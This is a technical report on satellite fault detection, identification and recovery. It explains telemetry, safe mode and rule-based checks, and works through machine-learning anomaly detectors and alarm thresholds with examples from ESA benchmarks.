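# Machine learning for fault detection, identification and recovery in satellites

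## How satellites detect faults and recover from them

Fault detection, identification and recovery (FDIR) is the set of functions that detect, locate and respond to defects in a satellite. Many engineers say "isolation" instead of "identification", but both words mean finding out which piece of equipment is at fault. Software and dedicated electronics on board perform some of these functions, and engineers on the ground perform the rest. The on-board part consists mainly of fixed rules that designers wrote before launch, such as switching off a unit when a temperature exceeds a set value. Machine learning offers another way to detect problems, in which engineers fit a model to data recorded from a healthy satellite and the model then flags behaviour that departs from the pattern. Agencies and manufacturers are adding such models, mostly without removing any of the older rules.

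### What a satellite reports about itself

A satellite records temperatures, voltages, motor currents, counters and on/off flags, and sends these records, called telemetry, to the ground by radio. One quantity followed over time, such as the current of one motor, is a channel. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) reports that a satellite can have up to thousands of channels, with varying sampling rates and with gaps where communication dropped out. Operators, the spacecraft operations engineers who monitor and command the satellite from the ground, send it instructions called telecommands. A telecommand can change telemetry without any fault, as when switching on a heater raises a temperature. One mission in the paper's dataset executed 698 different telecommands a total of 1.6 million times in 14 years, so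 operators often need to know the preceding command to interpret a reading.

Each telemetry channel belongs to a subsystem. Solar arrays, batteries and switches make up the power subsystem. Heaters and radiators keep equipment within its temperature range, an on-board computer runs the software, and radios communicate with Earth. The attitude and orbit control system (AOCS) points and steers the satellite. The payload is the equipment the mission exists to operate, such as a camera or a communications antenna. Reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels, do much of the pointing. When a motor speeds up its wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an Earth-observation satellite with four reaction wheels and four channels for each wheel. Faults spread easily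 between subsystems. For example, a wheel that stops can leave the solar arrays facing away from the Sun, and the batteries then drain.

Operators cannot monitor a satellite continuously. According to Airbus Defence and Space's *ADAP Project Executive Summary Report* (2023), gaps in contact last up to 24 hours for Earth-observation missions and some days for deep-space ones. Staffing also limits monitoring. According to *Integral operations*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), a single on-call engineer covered both ESA's gamma-ray observatory Integral and the X-ray observatory XMM-Newton outside working hours. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which sets standards for European space projects, therefore ties a satellite's autonomy to its ground coverage. Under ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), designers must allow for the expected coverage, the longest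 unplanned loss of ground contact and the outage the mission can accept. The satellite must also stay safe for a specified period after any single failure, without help from Earth.

### From one bad reading to safe mode

Most on-board detection starts with a limit check, a rule that raises an alarm when a channel leaves a fixed range. ECSS also asks for expected-value checks, which compare a status with the value it should have, and delta checks, which measure how much a channel has changed. Designers can make a check depend on the operating mode, so that a wheel has one limit on its current while it accelerates and another while it holds its speed. Operators can change the limits later by telecommand.

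A single out-of-range reading is a poor reason to act, because sensors glitch and charged particles upset electronics. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter once rebooted and went into safe mode while behind Mars. One possible cause, according to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*, was a cosmic-ray hit that produced a false voltage reading for 9 microseconds. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* that on European satellites, a check typically has to fail for a set number of consecutive samples before it triggers a response. This confirmation time filters out glitches but lets a real fault continue a little longer.

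Once a fault is confirmed, the software looks up how to respond. Gallon and colleagues describe how European missions do this using the Packet Utilization Standard, a common set of on-board services. A functional monitor combines checks on single channels using AND and OR. The monitor raises an event with an identifying number, another service links that number to a recovery action, and the computer runs the action as a stored procedure or a sequence of requests. Engineers can trace and test every step before launch.

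ECSS asks designers to handle each fault at the lowest level that can, and to pass it up only when that level fails. Missions number the levels differently. Gallon and colleagues describe five, while *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) numbers them from 0 to 3. A typical arrangement is as follows.

| Where the response happens | Typical trigger | Typical response |
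|---|---|---|
| Inside the unit | The unit's own built-in test | The unit corrects or resets itself |
| On-board software, for one unit | A channel stays outside its limits | Retry the command, restart the unit, switch to a redundant one |
| On-board software, for a subsystem | Sensors disagree, or pointing drifts | Reconfigure the subsystem, or enter safe mode |
| Dedicated electronics | The main computer stops responding | Restart the computer or start its spare, often in safe mode |
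| Ground | Anything the satellite could not resolve | Diagnose the fault and command the recovery |

Safe mode is the general fallback. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines it as a state with non-essential equipment off, in which the spacecraft holds an attitude that keeps it charged, thermally stable and open to commands. Entering safe mode requires much less information about the fault than gentler responses do. The software only has to detect a fault to retreat to safety ("fail-safe" design), but to continue the mission ("fail-operational" design) it must also isolate the fault by identifying which unit to replace. *Generic AOCS/GNC Techniques & Design Framework for FDIR* (Reggio, Bergner and Hirth, 2018) bases its design method for attitude control on this difference.

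When a reaction wheel's bearing begins to stick, for example, the motor draws more current to hold its speed, and the current eventually crosses its limit. The software waits out the confirmation time, then restarts the wheel's electronics. If the current is still too high, the software marks the wheel as failed, switches it off and spins up a spare. The satellite keeps operating, and the operators read about the event at the next contact. If the spare does not start, the satellite drifts off its target, a separate monitor on pointing error trips, and the satellite enters safe mode. Operators then retrieve the event reports and stored telemetry, work out what happened, choose a set of wheels that still works and command the satellite out of safe mode step by step. ECSS allows a satellite to enter its survival mode automatically but requires recovery from it to take place under ground control.

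ESA's *Three hours to save Integral* (2021) reports that one of the Integral spacecraft's three active reaction wheels turned off without warning on 22 September 2021, probably after a charged particle struck its electronics. The wheel's momentum passed into the spacecraft, which began to spin. Safe mode started but did not work, because it used thrusters to turn the spacecraft towards the Sun and the propulsion system had failed the year before, as ESA's *Safe at last* explains. Operators restarted the wheel, but Integral kept turning at about 17 degrees per minute. Data came down only in short bursts, and the batteries had perhaps three hours left. The team extended this to more than six hours by switching off instruments and other equipment. With help from industry, it then worked out a series of wheel-speed commands to slow the spin, and it had the spacecraft fully under control about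 three hours after sending them. Integral started rotating again a few hours later, and the team repeated the procedure. Scientific observation resumed on 1 October.

The on-board rules had worked as intended, but they were written for a satellite with working thrusters. ESA's engineers then disabled the old safe mode and began writing a new automatic sequence to do what the operators had done by hand, but faster.

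### What safe mode costs

Safe mode interrupts the mission even when it works perfectly. In April 2025, NASA's Jupiter orbiter Juno entered safe mode about an hour before its 71st close pass of the planet, and again 45 minutes after it. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, the spacecraft behaved as designed, so its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

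Pujari and colleagues estimated how long spacecraft take to recover from safe mode, using a database of 240 safe-mode events from 21 interplanetary spacecraft. They fitted the recovery times with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve in reliability work, under which the probability of having recovered after *t* hours is 1 − exp(−(*t*/59.0)^1.144). That gives a 71.5 percent chance of recovery within 72 hours and a median recovery time of about 43 hours. A more flexible curve fits the recovery data better and gives 74.5 percent within 72 hours. By the same method, the chance that the next safe-mode event occurs within 400 days is about 80 percent. The full outage lasts from the event until normal operations resume, so it also includes the wait for the next scheduled contact and the signal travel time. Pujari and colleagues assumed one contact every three days for a proposed Mars orbiter.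 These figures should not be applied to satellites near Earth, which generally have more frequent contact.

Designers accept the drawbacks of safe mode because the alternative can be the loss of the satellite. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) uses the German satellite Eu:CROPIS as a case study. The satellite's software restarts a faulty control unit, then tries the redundant one, and enters safe mode if that is also faulty. Safe mode is meant to give operators as much time as possible to analyse the problem. However, ECSS warns against overly cautious FDIR, such as sending the whole spacecraft into safe mode because of a fault in one payload.

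### Faults, anomalies and false alarms

The sticking bearing is a fault, a defect in a unit. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its usual condition. A fault may lead to a failure, the loss of a function, which in this example occurs when the wheel can no longer turn the satellite. Usage varies, and ECSS uses the F in FDIR to mean "failure". An anomaly is unusual and unwanted telemetry, such as the climbing motor current, that may reveal a fault or a failure.

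Unusual telemetry can also be harmless. Kotowski and colleagues use the term "rare nominal event" for atypical behaviour that operators expect or have planned, such as a manoeuvre, a calibration or a commanded reset. An uncommanded reset is an anomaly. In one of their two benchmark missions, engineers marked 613 rare nominal events and only 31 anomalies, so a detector that flagged all unusual behaviour would mostly raise false alarms.

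In the rest of this report, a detector is a learned model together with the rule that turns its output into an alarm. Training adjusts the model to example data, often records of normal operation only, because real faults are rare. A false alarm is one that matches no real event. Detectors are measured by precision, the share of alarms that are real events, and recall, the share of real events that raise an alarm. If a year of telemetry contains 20 events and a detector raises 10 alarms, 8 of which each match a different event, its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/20. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, and operators have to investigate every extra alarm.

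### Where fixed rules fall short

Some faults never push a reading outside its permitted range. Airbus Defence and Space reports such a case from one satellite in a constellation of four. A payload antenna had a design error that nobody had found on the ground. Its temperature normally swings widely with sunlight, so engineers had set wide limits to avoid false alarms. When the fault occurred, temperatures rose steeply across the payload in a combination never seen in normal operation, but each stayed within its own limits. The fault ended in an electrical discharge that permanently damaged the antenna. A delta check on the rate of heating might have caught it, but the designers had not included one because they had not foreseen the fault. Every rule-based check has this limitation, since someone must think of a problem before writing a rule to detect it.

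A more ordinary example is a stuck sensor, which repeats one plausible value and so passes any limit check. Gallon and colleagues note that the usual way to find it is to wait until other quantities go out of range as a result. By then the fault has reached a higher level of the hierarchy, and *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out that the response there is more drastic. Limit checks also miss slow wear until it is far advanced.

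The other gap is the delay while operators on the ground find the cause. In the antenna case, operators could not see the anomaly until four hours after it occurred, and the unit was lost. Once operators see a fault, they must still trace it to its source. Another fault in the same constellation began when very cold winter air in the upper atmosphere caused errors in the sensors that locate the edge of the Earth. Every unit passed its own health checks. The pointing estimate went wrong, which tripped the attitude monitor and triggered safe mode, but nothing in the alarm pointed to the sensors. ESA's *Machine Learning-based on board autonomy, failure prognostics and detection* describes conventional FDIR as good at detecting single failures but limited in isolating them and in handling combinations of faults.

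Airbus Defence and Space ran a learned detector over the recorded antenna telemetry. On most of 49 thermal channels, it flagged a problem before the time operators had marked as the start of the anomaly. The test replayed a known event, so it shows that the data contained early signs of the anomaly, but not how well the detector would have performed in daily service.

### Where a learned detector can sit

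A machine learning detector poses the least risk when it runs on the ground and only advises the operators. It reads telemetry after it has arrived and shows its alarms to the operators, who decide what to do. It can run on ordinary computers, and a mistake wastes the operators' attention but does not damage the satellite. However, it cannot shorten the gaps in contact, and it has less data to work with because the radio link delivers only part of what the satellite measures (Murphy, Ward and Mac Namee, 2021, *Low-power boards enabling ML-based approaches to FDIR in space-based applications*).

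An onboard advisory system analyzes the satellite's measurements and reports what it finds, without changing the satellite's configuration. The detector developed by Capelli and colleagues fits this role. Each alert includes evidence about the shape of the disturbance and the wheel in which it is strongest, which can help locate the fault. The response may still have to wait for instructions from the ground.

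In the third position, the detector triggers a recovery action. Gallon and colleagues connected a neural network to the conventional event-and-action chain in a simulator of Astrone KI, a drone-like spacecraft for exploring asteroids and other small bodies. The network detects stuck sensor values, and the existing rules carry out the response. This removes the delay, but a false alarm can then switch off a healthy unit. Designers therefore keep the conventional FDIR running as a fallback and put a safety cage around the model, using conventional means to block or override unsafe outputs. Giving the model more authority can also put the software in a stricter criticality category, the European grade that determines how thoroughly engineers must verify it. Letting a model choose the recovery is further off. *Space AI* (2025), a review of the field, treats learned recovery policies as something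 to explore in simulation.

ESA's *Fault detection, isolation and recovery* summarises SMART-FDIR, a study that the Italian manufacturer Alenia Spazio and the Politecnico di Milano carried out from June 2002 to June 2003. The team built a software prototype in three rounds, adding detection, then identification, then isolation and recovery, and compared it with the planned FDIR of GOCE, ESA's gravity-mapping satellite. For detection, they modelled normal behaviour from time series because the subsystems interacted too closely to write equations for the whole system. The prototype identified faults using a logical model of causes and effects. For recovery, it compared the penalties of the permitted changes of state and picked the most convenient path.

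The study concluded, in general terms, that artificial intelligence "has to be considered" for on-board FDIR. It also found that AI developers needed to join the design earlier and that the space sector had no guidelines for developing such software. Progress on common guidance has been slow. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) presented a new edition of the voluntary European handbook on FDIR. The handbook's working group had taken up AI-based methods but postponed them to a later edition because ongoing projects had not yet provided enough information.

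## How a detector learns normal telemetry and scores departures from it

A learned detector turns each stretch of telemetry into an anomaly score, a number that rises as the telemetry departs from what the model learned as normal. Each type of model computes the score differently, and each catches some faults and misses others. All of them depend on how engineers prepare the telemetry.

### Preparing the telemetry

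Most models need a table with one row for each time step and one column for each channel. Raw telemetry does not fit that format because it has uneven sampling rates, gaps, and a mixture of measurements, counters and status values.

The usual way to build the table is forward filling, or zero-order hold, which gives each cell the channel's most recent value. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues use it in *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, a later version of their benchmark paper, because it relies only on past data and creates no impossible values. Interpolating between a status of 0 ("off") and 2 ("calibrating"), for example, would give 1 ("standby"), a state the unit was never in.

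After forward filling, a channel that stopped reporting an hour ago looks the same as one that has held its value for an hour, and both look like a stuck sensor. The table also hides changes in the sampling rate. On three days in one ESA mission's training data, a rapidly changing rate left small gaps in six channels, and many algorithms flagged the gaps as anomalies.

Short events can vanish if they begin and end between two time steps. To prevent this, Kotowski and colleagues copy the last sample that engineers marked as part of the event into the next time step. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method. The correction needs annotations, which live telemetry does not have, so a detector may find a brief spike in the benchmark that it would never receive in service.

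Engineers then standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts degrees and amperes on a common scale. Kotowski and colleagues calculate both figures from nominal training data, because past anomalies would inflate the standard deviation and make new ones look small. The figures can go out of date. In one of the missions, several groups of channels shift severely during the last 18 months, and healthy readings can look extreme after such a shift. Standardisation also exaggerates tiny changes in a channel that hardly varied during training.

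Counters only rise, so the benchmark replaces them with their change from one step to the next. It numbers status values in order of first appearance, a method that Kotowski and colleagues themselves call very naive. A model that measures distances will treat "calibrating" (2) as further from "off" (0) than "standby" (1) is, although the numbers reflect only the order in which the states first appeared.

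Each telecommand gets its own column, with a 1 at the time step when the command ran and a 0 everywhere else, so that the model can take commands into account, as an operator does. The 1 lasts a single time step, but the effect of switching on a heater can last for hours, and the model has to learn the connection. Hundreds of columns that are almost entirely zeros are also hard to learn from. For models that use every channel, Kotowski and colleagues cut one mission's 698 telecommands to 11 and the other's 123 to 4. They kept commands that operators considered useful and that ran more than twice in the training data and at least once in the test data. These models have no record of the other commands, so they cannot use them to explain changes in the telemetry.

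### A fault that stays within limits

Suppose a detector monitors a reaction wheel's speed and motor current. In this invented example, the healthy wheel's speed averages 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) with a standard deviation of 500, and its current averages 0.50 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.10. Drag increases with speed, so speed and current rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. The limit checks allow 0 to 4,000 rpm and 0.10 to 0.90 amperes.

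The wheel now draws 0.65 amperes, which is normal at 2,750 rpm but far too much at 1,250 rpm, where it could mean that a bearing is starting to stick. The limit checks raise no alarm in either case because the current and speed both stay within their ranges.

A joint model scores the combination. One of the simplest uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, write as

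d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the reading, μ holds the channel means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the channels vary together. For two standardised channels z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The healthy reading has z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, which gives d² = 0.225/0.0975 = 2.3. The suspect reading has z₁ = −1.5 and z₂ = 1.5, so the middle term changes sign and d² = 8.775/0.0975 = 90.

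| | Healthy reading | Suspect reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 2,750 rpm | 1,250 rpm |
| Motor current | 0.65 A | 0.65 A |
| Standardised values | +1.5 and +1.5 | −1.5 and +1.5 |
| Limit checks | No alarm | No alarm |
| ECOD score | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.5 | 9.5 |

If healthy readings follow a Gaussian distribution, only one in a thousand has a distance above 3.7, so 9.5 stands out clearly.

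Some learned detectors would still miss this fault. ECOD, which Nguyen and colleagues also test, scores each channel separately. It takes the negative logarithm of the share of training readings that are at least as extreme in the same direction, then adds the results across channels. In the example, the share in each channel is about 0.067 for both readings, so their scores are identical.

The benchmark contains a real case of this kind, in which channel 81 of one mission diverged from channel 73 for almost ten hours. Kotowski and colleagues report that the anomaly can be detected only by looking at both channels over a suitable period.

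### Distance, density and isolation

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal readings form a single elliptical cloud. A satellite that alternates between sunlight and shadow, or between observing and manoeuvring, may produce several clouds with empty space between them. An abnormal reading in that space can lie close to the overall mean and so get a low anomaly score.

Nearest-neighbour methods do not assume that normal data have a particular shape. They store the training readings and score a new one by its distance to the k-th closest, with k = 5 in the ESA benchmark. A combination of values unlike any in the training data therefore scores high. The method depends heavily on standardisation, since a channel with large numbers would otherwise dominate the distance. If the training data contain several similar anomalies, another of the same kind will have close neighbours and score low.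 Searching years of readings also takes a lot of computation.

Normal readings may lie close together in one operating mode and far apart in another, so the same distance can be unusual in the first mode but ordinary in the second. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density of data around a reading with the density around its neighbours. Alcarria and colleagues use it for the ESA mission with more distinct clusters. Their score weights the local outlier factor at 0.7 and the distance from the nearest cluster centre at 0.3. For the steadier mission they use an autoencoder, because single general-purpose models did poorly on the two missions in early experiments. They based this choice on analysing both missions' complete data, including the months they later tested on, so it had some benefit of hindsight.

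Kernel density estimation places a small bump, or kernel, K on each of the n training readings xᵢ and adds them up to estimate the probability density:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ), with score −log p(x)

A kernel-based detector can model several clusters at once, though a single kernel width may be too wide for a tight cluster and too narrow for a loose one. The number of channels is a larger difficulty because, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

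An isolation forest does without distances and densities. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, describe the procedure. The algorithm draws a random sample of readings, picks a channel at random and cuts the sample at a random value within that channel's range. It cuts each part again until every reading is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Unusual readings tend to end up alone after only a few cuts. The algorithm builds many such trees and calculates the score

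s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the reading and c is a reference value for the sample size. For samples of 256 readings, c is about 10.2. A reading isolated after 4 cuts then scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 cuts scores 0.44.

The method is fast and does not depend on the scale of the channels, but each cut uses only one channel. With 58 channels, a path of ten cuts includes both wheel channels only about 2 percent of the time, so the forest can easily miss a broken relation between them. Because the cuts run only parallel to the axes, they also pile up in some regions that contain little data, and equally unusual readings can get different scores. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) describes this problem and proposes cuts at other angles. Szalai and Horváth avoid the problem by instead linking the readings into a tree by distance, but their method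 was only about as accurate as the ordinary forest on general benchmarks.

All these methods ignore the order of events if they are given one row at a time. A temperature that is normal in sunlight but wrong in shadow can pass unnoticed unless another channel shows where the satellite is. Engineers can supply some history by joining consecutive rows into a window, as Kotowski and colleagues did for one version of the isolation forest. They shortened the window from the default 100 rows to 17 because they would otherwise have run out of memory.

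### Forecasting

A forecasting model predicts the next readings from recent ones, and the score is the prediction error. In its simplest form this is

s(t) = |x(t) − x̂(t)|

where x̂(t) is the forecast. If the wheel in the example has been running at 1,250 rpm, a good forecast of its current is about 0.36 amperes. The actual 0.65 gives an error of 0.29, roughly nine times the usual error. Telemanom, NASA's widely used forecasting detector, takes 250 past samples by default and predicts the next 10 with an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one time step to the next.

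This approach suits channels with regular cycles because it can flag a normal value that comes at the wrong time. It works badly when changes depend on decisions made on the ground. Kotowski and colleagues found one of their missions particularly difficult for Telemanom because the mission had no clear periodicity and many commanded events that could not be forecast.

A fault can also affect the forecasts. If a current jumps to a new level and stays there, the first readings after the jump produce large errors. With one sample every 30 seconds, all 250 input samples come from the new level after about two hours. The model may then predict that level correctly, so the score falls even though the fault remains. Slow wear may never produce a large error, because the recent readings already include almost all of the change.

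The original Telemanom treated all its training data as free of anomalies. Kotowski and colleagues changed it to train only on continuous nominal stretches of more than 260 samples. They also let one model predict many channels at once, because training a separate model for each could have taken months on a single computer.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a window of telemetry into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the window from the code. Training on normal data minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Alcarria and colleagues use the mean squared error as the score:

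s = (1/LF) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̂ᵢⱼ)²

where L is the number of time steps, F is the number of channels and x̂ᵢⱼ is the rebuilt value. They use 64 time steps and a code of 16 numbers. Engineers expect the score to be high for anomalies because the network has learned to rebuild only normal patterns.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this expectation can fail for linear autoencoders. The paper's simplest example applies to the two wheel channels. An autoencoder with a one-number code learns the line z₁ = z₂ and rebuilds every reading as the nearest point on it. It rebuilds the suspect reading (−1.5, 1.5) as (0, 0), with an error of 2.25, and the healthy reading (1.5, 1.5) exactly. But it also rebuilds (8, 8) with zero error, even though that reading means 6,000 rpm and 1.3 amperes, both far outside their limits. The limit checks would catch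 this reading immediately, so an autoencoder should work alongside them rather than replace them. Bouman and Heskes also show that non-linear networks can fail in similar ways, both far outside the training data and in the gaps between its clusters.

If an autoencoder's code is too large, the network may learn to copy its input, faults included. The autoencoder of Capelli and colleagues reads 256 values, 16 samples from each of 16 wheel channels, and its code also has 256 numbers, so the size of the code did not force the network to compress anything. It still separated normal data from artificial faults very well.

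Anomalies hidden in the training data are another problem, because the network can learn to reconstruct them. Alcarria and colleagues remove extreme readings before training. They also retrain the model every month on the previous month's data, which helps it keep up with normal ageing but risks teaching it to treat slow wear as normal.

Some autoencoders also estimate how much each value normally varies. DC-VAE, one of the models Kotowski and colleagues adapted, outputs an expected value and a standard deviation for every sample, so the detector can compare each error with the usual spread at that moment. Transformers, networks that weigh all parts of a long window against each other, could in principle use the actual time of each reading, which would make forward filling unnecessary. Kotowski and colleagues tried two, but the published code was written for regularly sampled data, and neither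 gave reasonable results with its default settings.

### One-class networks

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, does not try to rebuild the telemetry. It trains a network φ to map normal windows close to a fixed point c, called the centre. *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) gives the score as the squared distance from it:

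s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

When most of the training data are normal, training simply minimises this distance. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), engineers choose the centre by training an autoencoder on normal data and averaging its codes. They then discard the decoder and continue training the encoder. The network can learn complicated relations between channels without having to reproduce every detail of the noise.

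The network can reach zero training error by mapping every input to c, but then every fault also scores zero and the detector is useless. Designers try to prevent this collapse by restricting the network, for instance by leaving out the constant terms that would let it produce the same output for any input. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes other remedies, including a penalty when the outputs within a training batch vary too little.

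Even without a collapse, the region around the centre may describe normal data poorly. Training pulls normal windows towards c but does not spread them evenly around it. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that this can leave a large empty space inside the sphere that encloses them. A fault that lands in that space scores as low as normal telemetry.

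### Classifiers trained on labelled faults

A supervised classifier learns from examples that engineers have labelled as normal (y = 0) or anomalous (y = 1). It outputs a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as the anomaly score, and training minimises

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Such a classifier can recognise a known fault from subtle signs. It can also learn that manoeuvres are harmless if engineers label them as normal. But the labels do not always match operators' needs. The ESA competition behind Allegrini and Pompei's *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) counted rare nominal events as targets, so a good entry had to flag them too.

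Allegrini and Pompei's method extracts short patterns called shapelets from labelled anomalies, slides them along new telemetry and records the best matches. Classifiers combine these matches with statistics such as the mean and slope, first within each channel and then across channels. If part of the training data contains too few anomalies, the method adds randomly generated shapes.

Graph networks represent the relations between channels explicitly. Nguyen and colleagues link two channels if the absolute value of their correlation in the training data exceeds a threshold. The network then combines each channel's recent history with that of its linked channels. Their graph convolutional network gives the links fixed weights, while their graph attention network calculates the weights from the current data, so one channel's influence on another can change with the satellite's situation. The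 attention network did far better with all channels than with a subset of six, perhaps because it had more related channels to compare.

The main obstacle to ordinary supervised training is the shortage of faults. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) cites a study that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft in more than a decade. ESA's three-mission dataset covers 25.5 years and contains 157 anomalies, only 8 of them from the third mission. Annotated events of every kind make up 1.8 percent of the first mission's data, so a classifier that labelled everything normal would be about 98 percent accurate.

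More examples of the same faults would help only partly, because a classifier may learn those faults and still miss a new one. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* argues that labelled anomalies rarely represent the full range, since an anomaly is anything that is not normal.

*The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) made supervised comparisons easier by publishing labelled data from ESA's OPS-SAT satellite with results for 30 algorithms. Of the dataset's 2,123 short fragments, 434 (about 20 percent) are anomalous, a far higher share than operators would see in practice. Each fragment covers only one channel, so it cannot show a broken relation between two channels.

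A compromise is to train mainly on normal data and add the few known anomalies. ESA's *Few-Shot Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) reports that the Polish company KP Labs tested this idea on OPS-SAT data. DeepSAD, which extends Deep SVDD to use labelled anomalies, beat most standard algorithms, but adding the labelled anomalies did not significantly change its results. DevNet, which trains a network to output the anomaly score directly, clearly improved even with very few labelled anomalies.

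### Synthetic faults

Engineers can also make faults by altering healthy telemetry. In the table, w(t) is the healthy reading at time t, a sets the size of the fault, and t₀ is when it starts.

| Fault | Altered reading | What it might represent |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | w(t) ± a throughout the window | A sensor with a constant bias |
| Step | w(t) ± a for part of the window | A sudden increase in friction |
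| Spike | w(t) ± a at one sample | A radiation-induced glitch |
| Drift | w(t) + r(t − t₀), where r is the rate | Gradual wear |
| Noise | w(t) + aν(t), where ν is random | A failing sensor or connection |

Synthetic faults can serve as labelled examples for training a classifier, and they can also help train an autoencoder. Bouman and Heskes describe methods that add noise to normal data and train the autoencoder to return the clean version, so that it does not learn to reproduce disturbances. For testing, engineers can generate as many synthetic faults as they want, with known start times and sizes.

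Capelli and colleagues tested their autoencoder on real wheel telemetry to which they had added synthetic noise, offsets, spikes, steps and changes in frequency content. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC was 1 for every fault type when the fault affected all 16 channels. When the fault affected only one wheel, the AUC was 0.97 for offsets and 1 for the other fault types.

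These faults were large, because Capelli and colleagues set the signal-to-noise ratio to 0 decibels, so the disturbance carried as much energy as the signal. They did not test drift, which is much harder to see in a short window. If wear raises a motor current by 0.1 amperes over 90 days, and the satellite records a value every 30 seconds, the current changes by about six millionths of an ampere in 16 samples, which a detector that finds every step could easily miss.

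Real faults also spread in ways these formulas do not reproduce. A sticking bearing raises the current, warms the motor and may disturb the satellite's pointing, each after a different delay. The on-board software may then restart the unit, which changes the telemetry again. Adding an offset to one channel instantly breaks its relation to the others, which can make the artificial fault easier for a joint model to find than a real one. Some real anomalies also come and go. In the ESA data, Kotowski and colleagues treat a series of short pointing disturbances with the same cause as one event, even though behaviour returns to normal between them. A simulator like the one Gallon and colleagues used can spread a fault between channels, but only through the connections its designers included.

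## How scores are turned into alarms

A detector raises an alarm when its anomaly score crosses a threshold, and the threshold can affect the results as much as the model does. Kotowski and colleagues ran three models on six channels of one ESA mission, each with a looser and a stricter threshold. The F0.5 score in the table combines precision P and recall R but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

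Precision here also drops when false alarms cover a large share of healthy time, so a detector cannot score well by raising one continuous alarm.

| Model | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each channel | 3 standard deviations | 0.001 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| Mean of each channel | 5 standard deviations | 0.288 | 0.169 | 0.253 |
| DC-VAE autoencoder | 3 standard deviations | 0.002 | 0.554 | 0.003 |
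| DC-VAE autoencoder | 5 standard deviations | 0.063 | 0.338 | 0.075 |
| Telemanom forecaster | Dynamic | 0.148 | 0.894 | 0.178 |
| Telemanom forecaster | Dynamic, ignoring errors below 0.007 | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |

With the threshold at five standard deviations, a model consisting only of each channel's average beat the autoencoder. The stricter threshold lowered recall every time, and Telemanom missed more than half of the events at its better setting.

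### Standard deviations and quantiles

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a reading x lies more than N standard deviations from the channel's mean:

|x − μ| > Nσ

If healthy readings followed a Gaussian distribution, 0.27 percent of them would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and about 6 in 10 million would lie more than five away. Fifty-eight channels, each read every 30 seconds, would then produce about 450 false detections a day with a threshold of three standard deviations and one every ten days with a threshold of five. Extreme values are far more common in real telemetry. When Kotowski and colleagues applied the five-standard-deviation rule to all 58 monitored channels of the same mission, its precision was 0.002. They blame noise and varying sampling rates for most of the false detections.

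Setting the threshold at a quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Engineers collect scores from healthy telemetry and set the threshold at, for example, the 98th percentile, so that 2 percent of those scores exceed it. The scores should come from data the model was not trained on. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on training scores tends to be too low.

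Very high quantiles need a lot of data, because a score that healthy telemetry exceeds once in a million readings may not appear in the sample at all. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it beyond them. Alcarria and colleagues start from the 98th percentile u and calculate the threshold

T = u + (σ/ξ)[(p/α)^ξ − 1]

where p is the share of scores above u, α is the target share above the final threshold, and σ and ξ describe the scale and shape of the fitted tail. They set α to 0.01, which is common enough to read directly from a month of scores, so the curve adds little at that level. Its real use would be for much rarer alarms.

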